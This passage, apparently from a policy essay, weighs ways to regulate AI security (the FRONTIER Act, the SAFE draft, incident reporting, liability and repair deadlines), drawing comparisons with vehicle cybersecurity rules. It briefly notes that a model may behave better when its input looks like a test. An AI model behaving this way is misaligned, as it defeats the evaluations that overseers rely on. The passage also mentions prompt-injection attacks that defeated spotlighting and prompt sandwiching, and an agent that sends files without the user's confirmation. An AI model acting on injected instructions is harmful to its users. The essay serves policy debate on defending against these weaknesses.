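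Compulsory reports could also supply the missing figures on how long repairs take. R155 has not done so, because its reports stay confidential. The July FRONTIER text would improve on this slightly by requiring a yearly public account to Congress of combined, anonymised incidents. However, the incident reports would have to give only the date of the incident, the reason it was critical and whether it involved internal use. Without the date of the repair, Congress would learn how many incidents there had been but not how long users had stayed exposed. The regulator could require that date by regulation, and developers could provide it with almost no effort.

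### The case against

Vehicle regulation arrived late. R155 became compulsory for all new cars in the EU 14 years after researchers warned General Motors. AI law has moved faster. The EU's duties for general-purpose models started less than three years after ChatGPT's release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks.

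A bill's checks would not take effect as soon as it passed. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start after 18 months, which Hashim considers the draft's biggest problem. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator has 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, whose first report could take another six months. Even if the regulator licensed a verifier on the day it finished the rules, the first report might not arrive for two years. By comparison, the weapons classifiers took 22 months to go from published attack to shipped product.

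Audits can also reward paperwork rather than protection. The yearly audit in the July text examines whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, so a developer that promises little could pass easily. A verifier's separate assessment is meant to address this by judging whether the protection is adequate, but the developer chooses the verifier. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and tells Congress's audit office to report on that independence every year, which suggests that its drafters saw the risk in this arrangement.

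Nobody yet has a test of AI safeguards as dependable as ADAC's relay test. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching might have passed a fixed approval test, although both failed once attackers adapted. A model may also behave better when its input looks like a test. Today's tests can find weaknesses, but a certificate based on them could give buyers more confidence than the evidence supports. This is a good reason to have skilled attackers do the testing, and to have the approval list what they tried and failed to do.

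Approval takes time as well, and a repair that arrives as a new model would have to wait for it. An approval that takes *A* months adds a term to the earlier sum of invention, shipping and replacement times:

time until half of the products in use are protected = *I* + *S* + *A* + *N*/2

A three-month approval process would have doubled the delay before OpenAI shipped its trained ranking of instructions. A regulator could avoid this by exempting changes that only add protection, such as a new classifier in front of an unchanged model, but it would need a way to confirm that a change does nothing else.

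The regulator would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. The paper counts roughly five leading developers. If each released six major models a year, as Anthropic's recent pace implies, CAISI would have to examine 30 a year, or more than one every two weeks. A well-funded agency could manage that, but a small one would have to either delay models or barely examine them.

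An unpredictable approval process may be worse than a clear rule or no rule at all. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) objects to the government's use of a rarely invoked power to issue an order to Anthropic in June. The senators who signed it argue that an ad hoc approach pushes customers towards Chinese open-weight models. If they are right, a badly run approval process could increase the number of model copies that nobody can repair.

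### Outside testing and incident reports

Some proposals would keep the outside checks but not require official permission. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance organisation, wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, because he expects fixed rules to go out of date (statement on the FRONTIER Act, Capitol Releases). The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a new private market is necessary and suggests that the government could assess five developers faster and more independently. A verifier that lost one of those developers for being too strict would lose a fifth of its market, which supports the institute's concern about independence.

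Industry groups object to the access that verifiers would need. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice says in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the auditing rules in an earlier draft could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The July text partly addresses this objection by letting developers impose security and confidentiality rules on verifiers.

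Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. A spokesperson told AFP that it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security programme (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

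Other proposals focus on collecting information. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers of certain models to report incidents to the Commerce Department. The June executive order also calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that companies could join voluntarily, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The clearinghouse could pass one report of a prompt injection to every developer whose agents share the weakness. Sharing reports this way would have helped car makers that learned of the PerfektBlue flaws a year late, but it would not make a company act on the information.

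### Liability and repair deadlines

Liability would make a developer pay for at least part of the harm caused by its delay. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block releases, though it would also override state AI laws. A duty of care could cover the ordinary prompt injections that the catastrophic-risk laws do not. But it is hard to decide what a careful developer would have done about an attack that nobody can fully stop. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the hardest part of such a scheme to be turning the principle of liability into a workable standard.

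A repair deadline is the most direct way to get fixes shipped sooner. The Zero Day Initiative's 120-day limit for conventional software would have been realistic for Whisper Leak but impossible to meet for prompt injection, which still has no complete fix.

A law could cover both cases by requiring the developer to either repair the weakness in time or restrict the function it exposes. In the calendar example, a developer without a fix after 120 days would have to stop its agent from sending files without the user's confirmation. Doctors took a similar approach with Abbott's older defibrillators. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act already use this basic idea. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the government would normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before restricting its model. However, those orders apply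 only to an imminent catastrophic risk. Extending them to every published attack would require a lower threshold and much milder restrictions.
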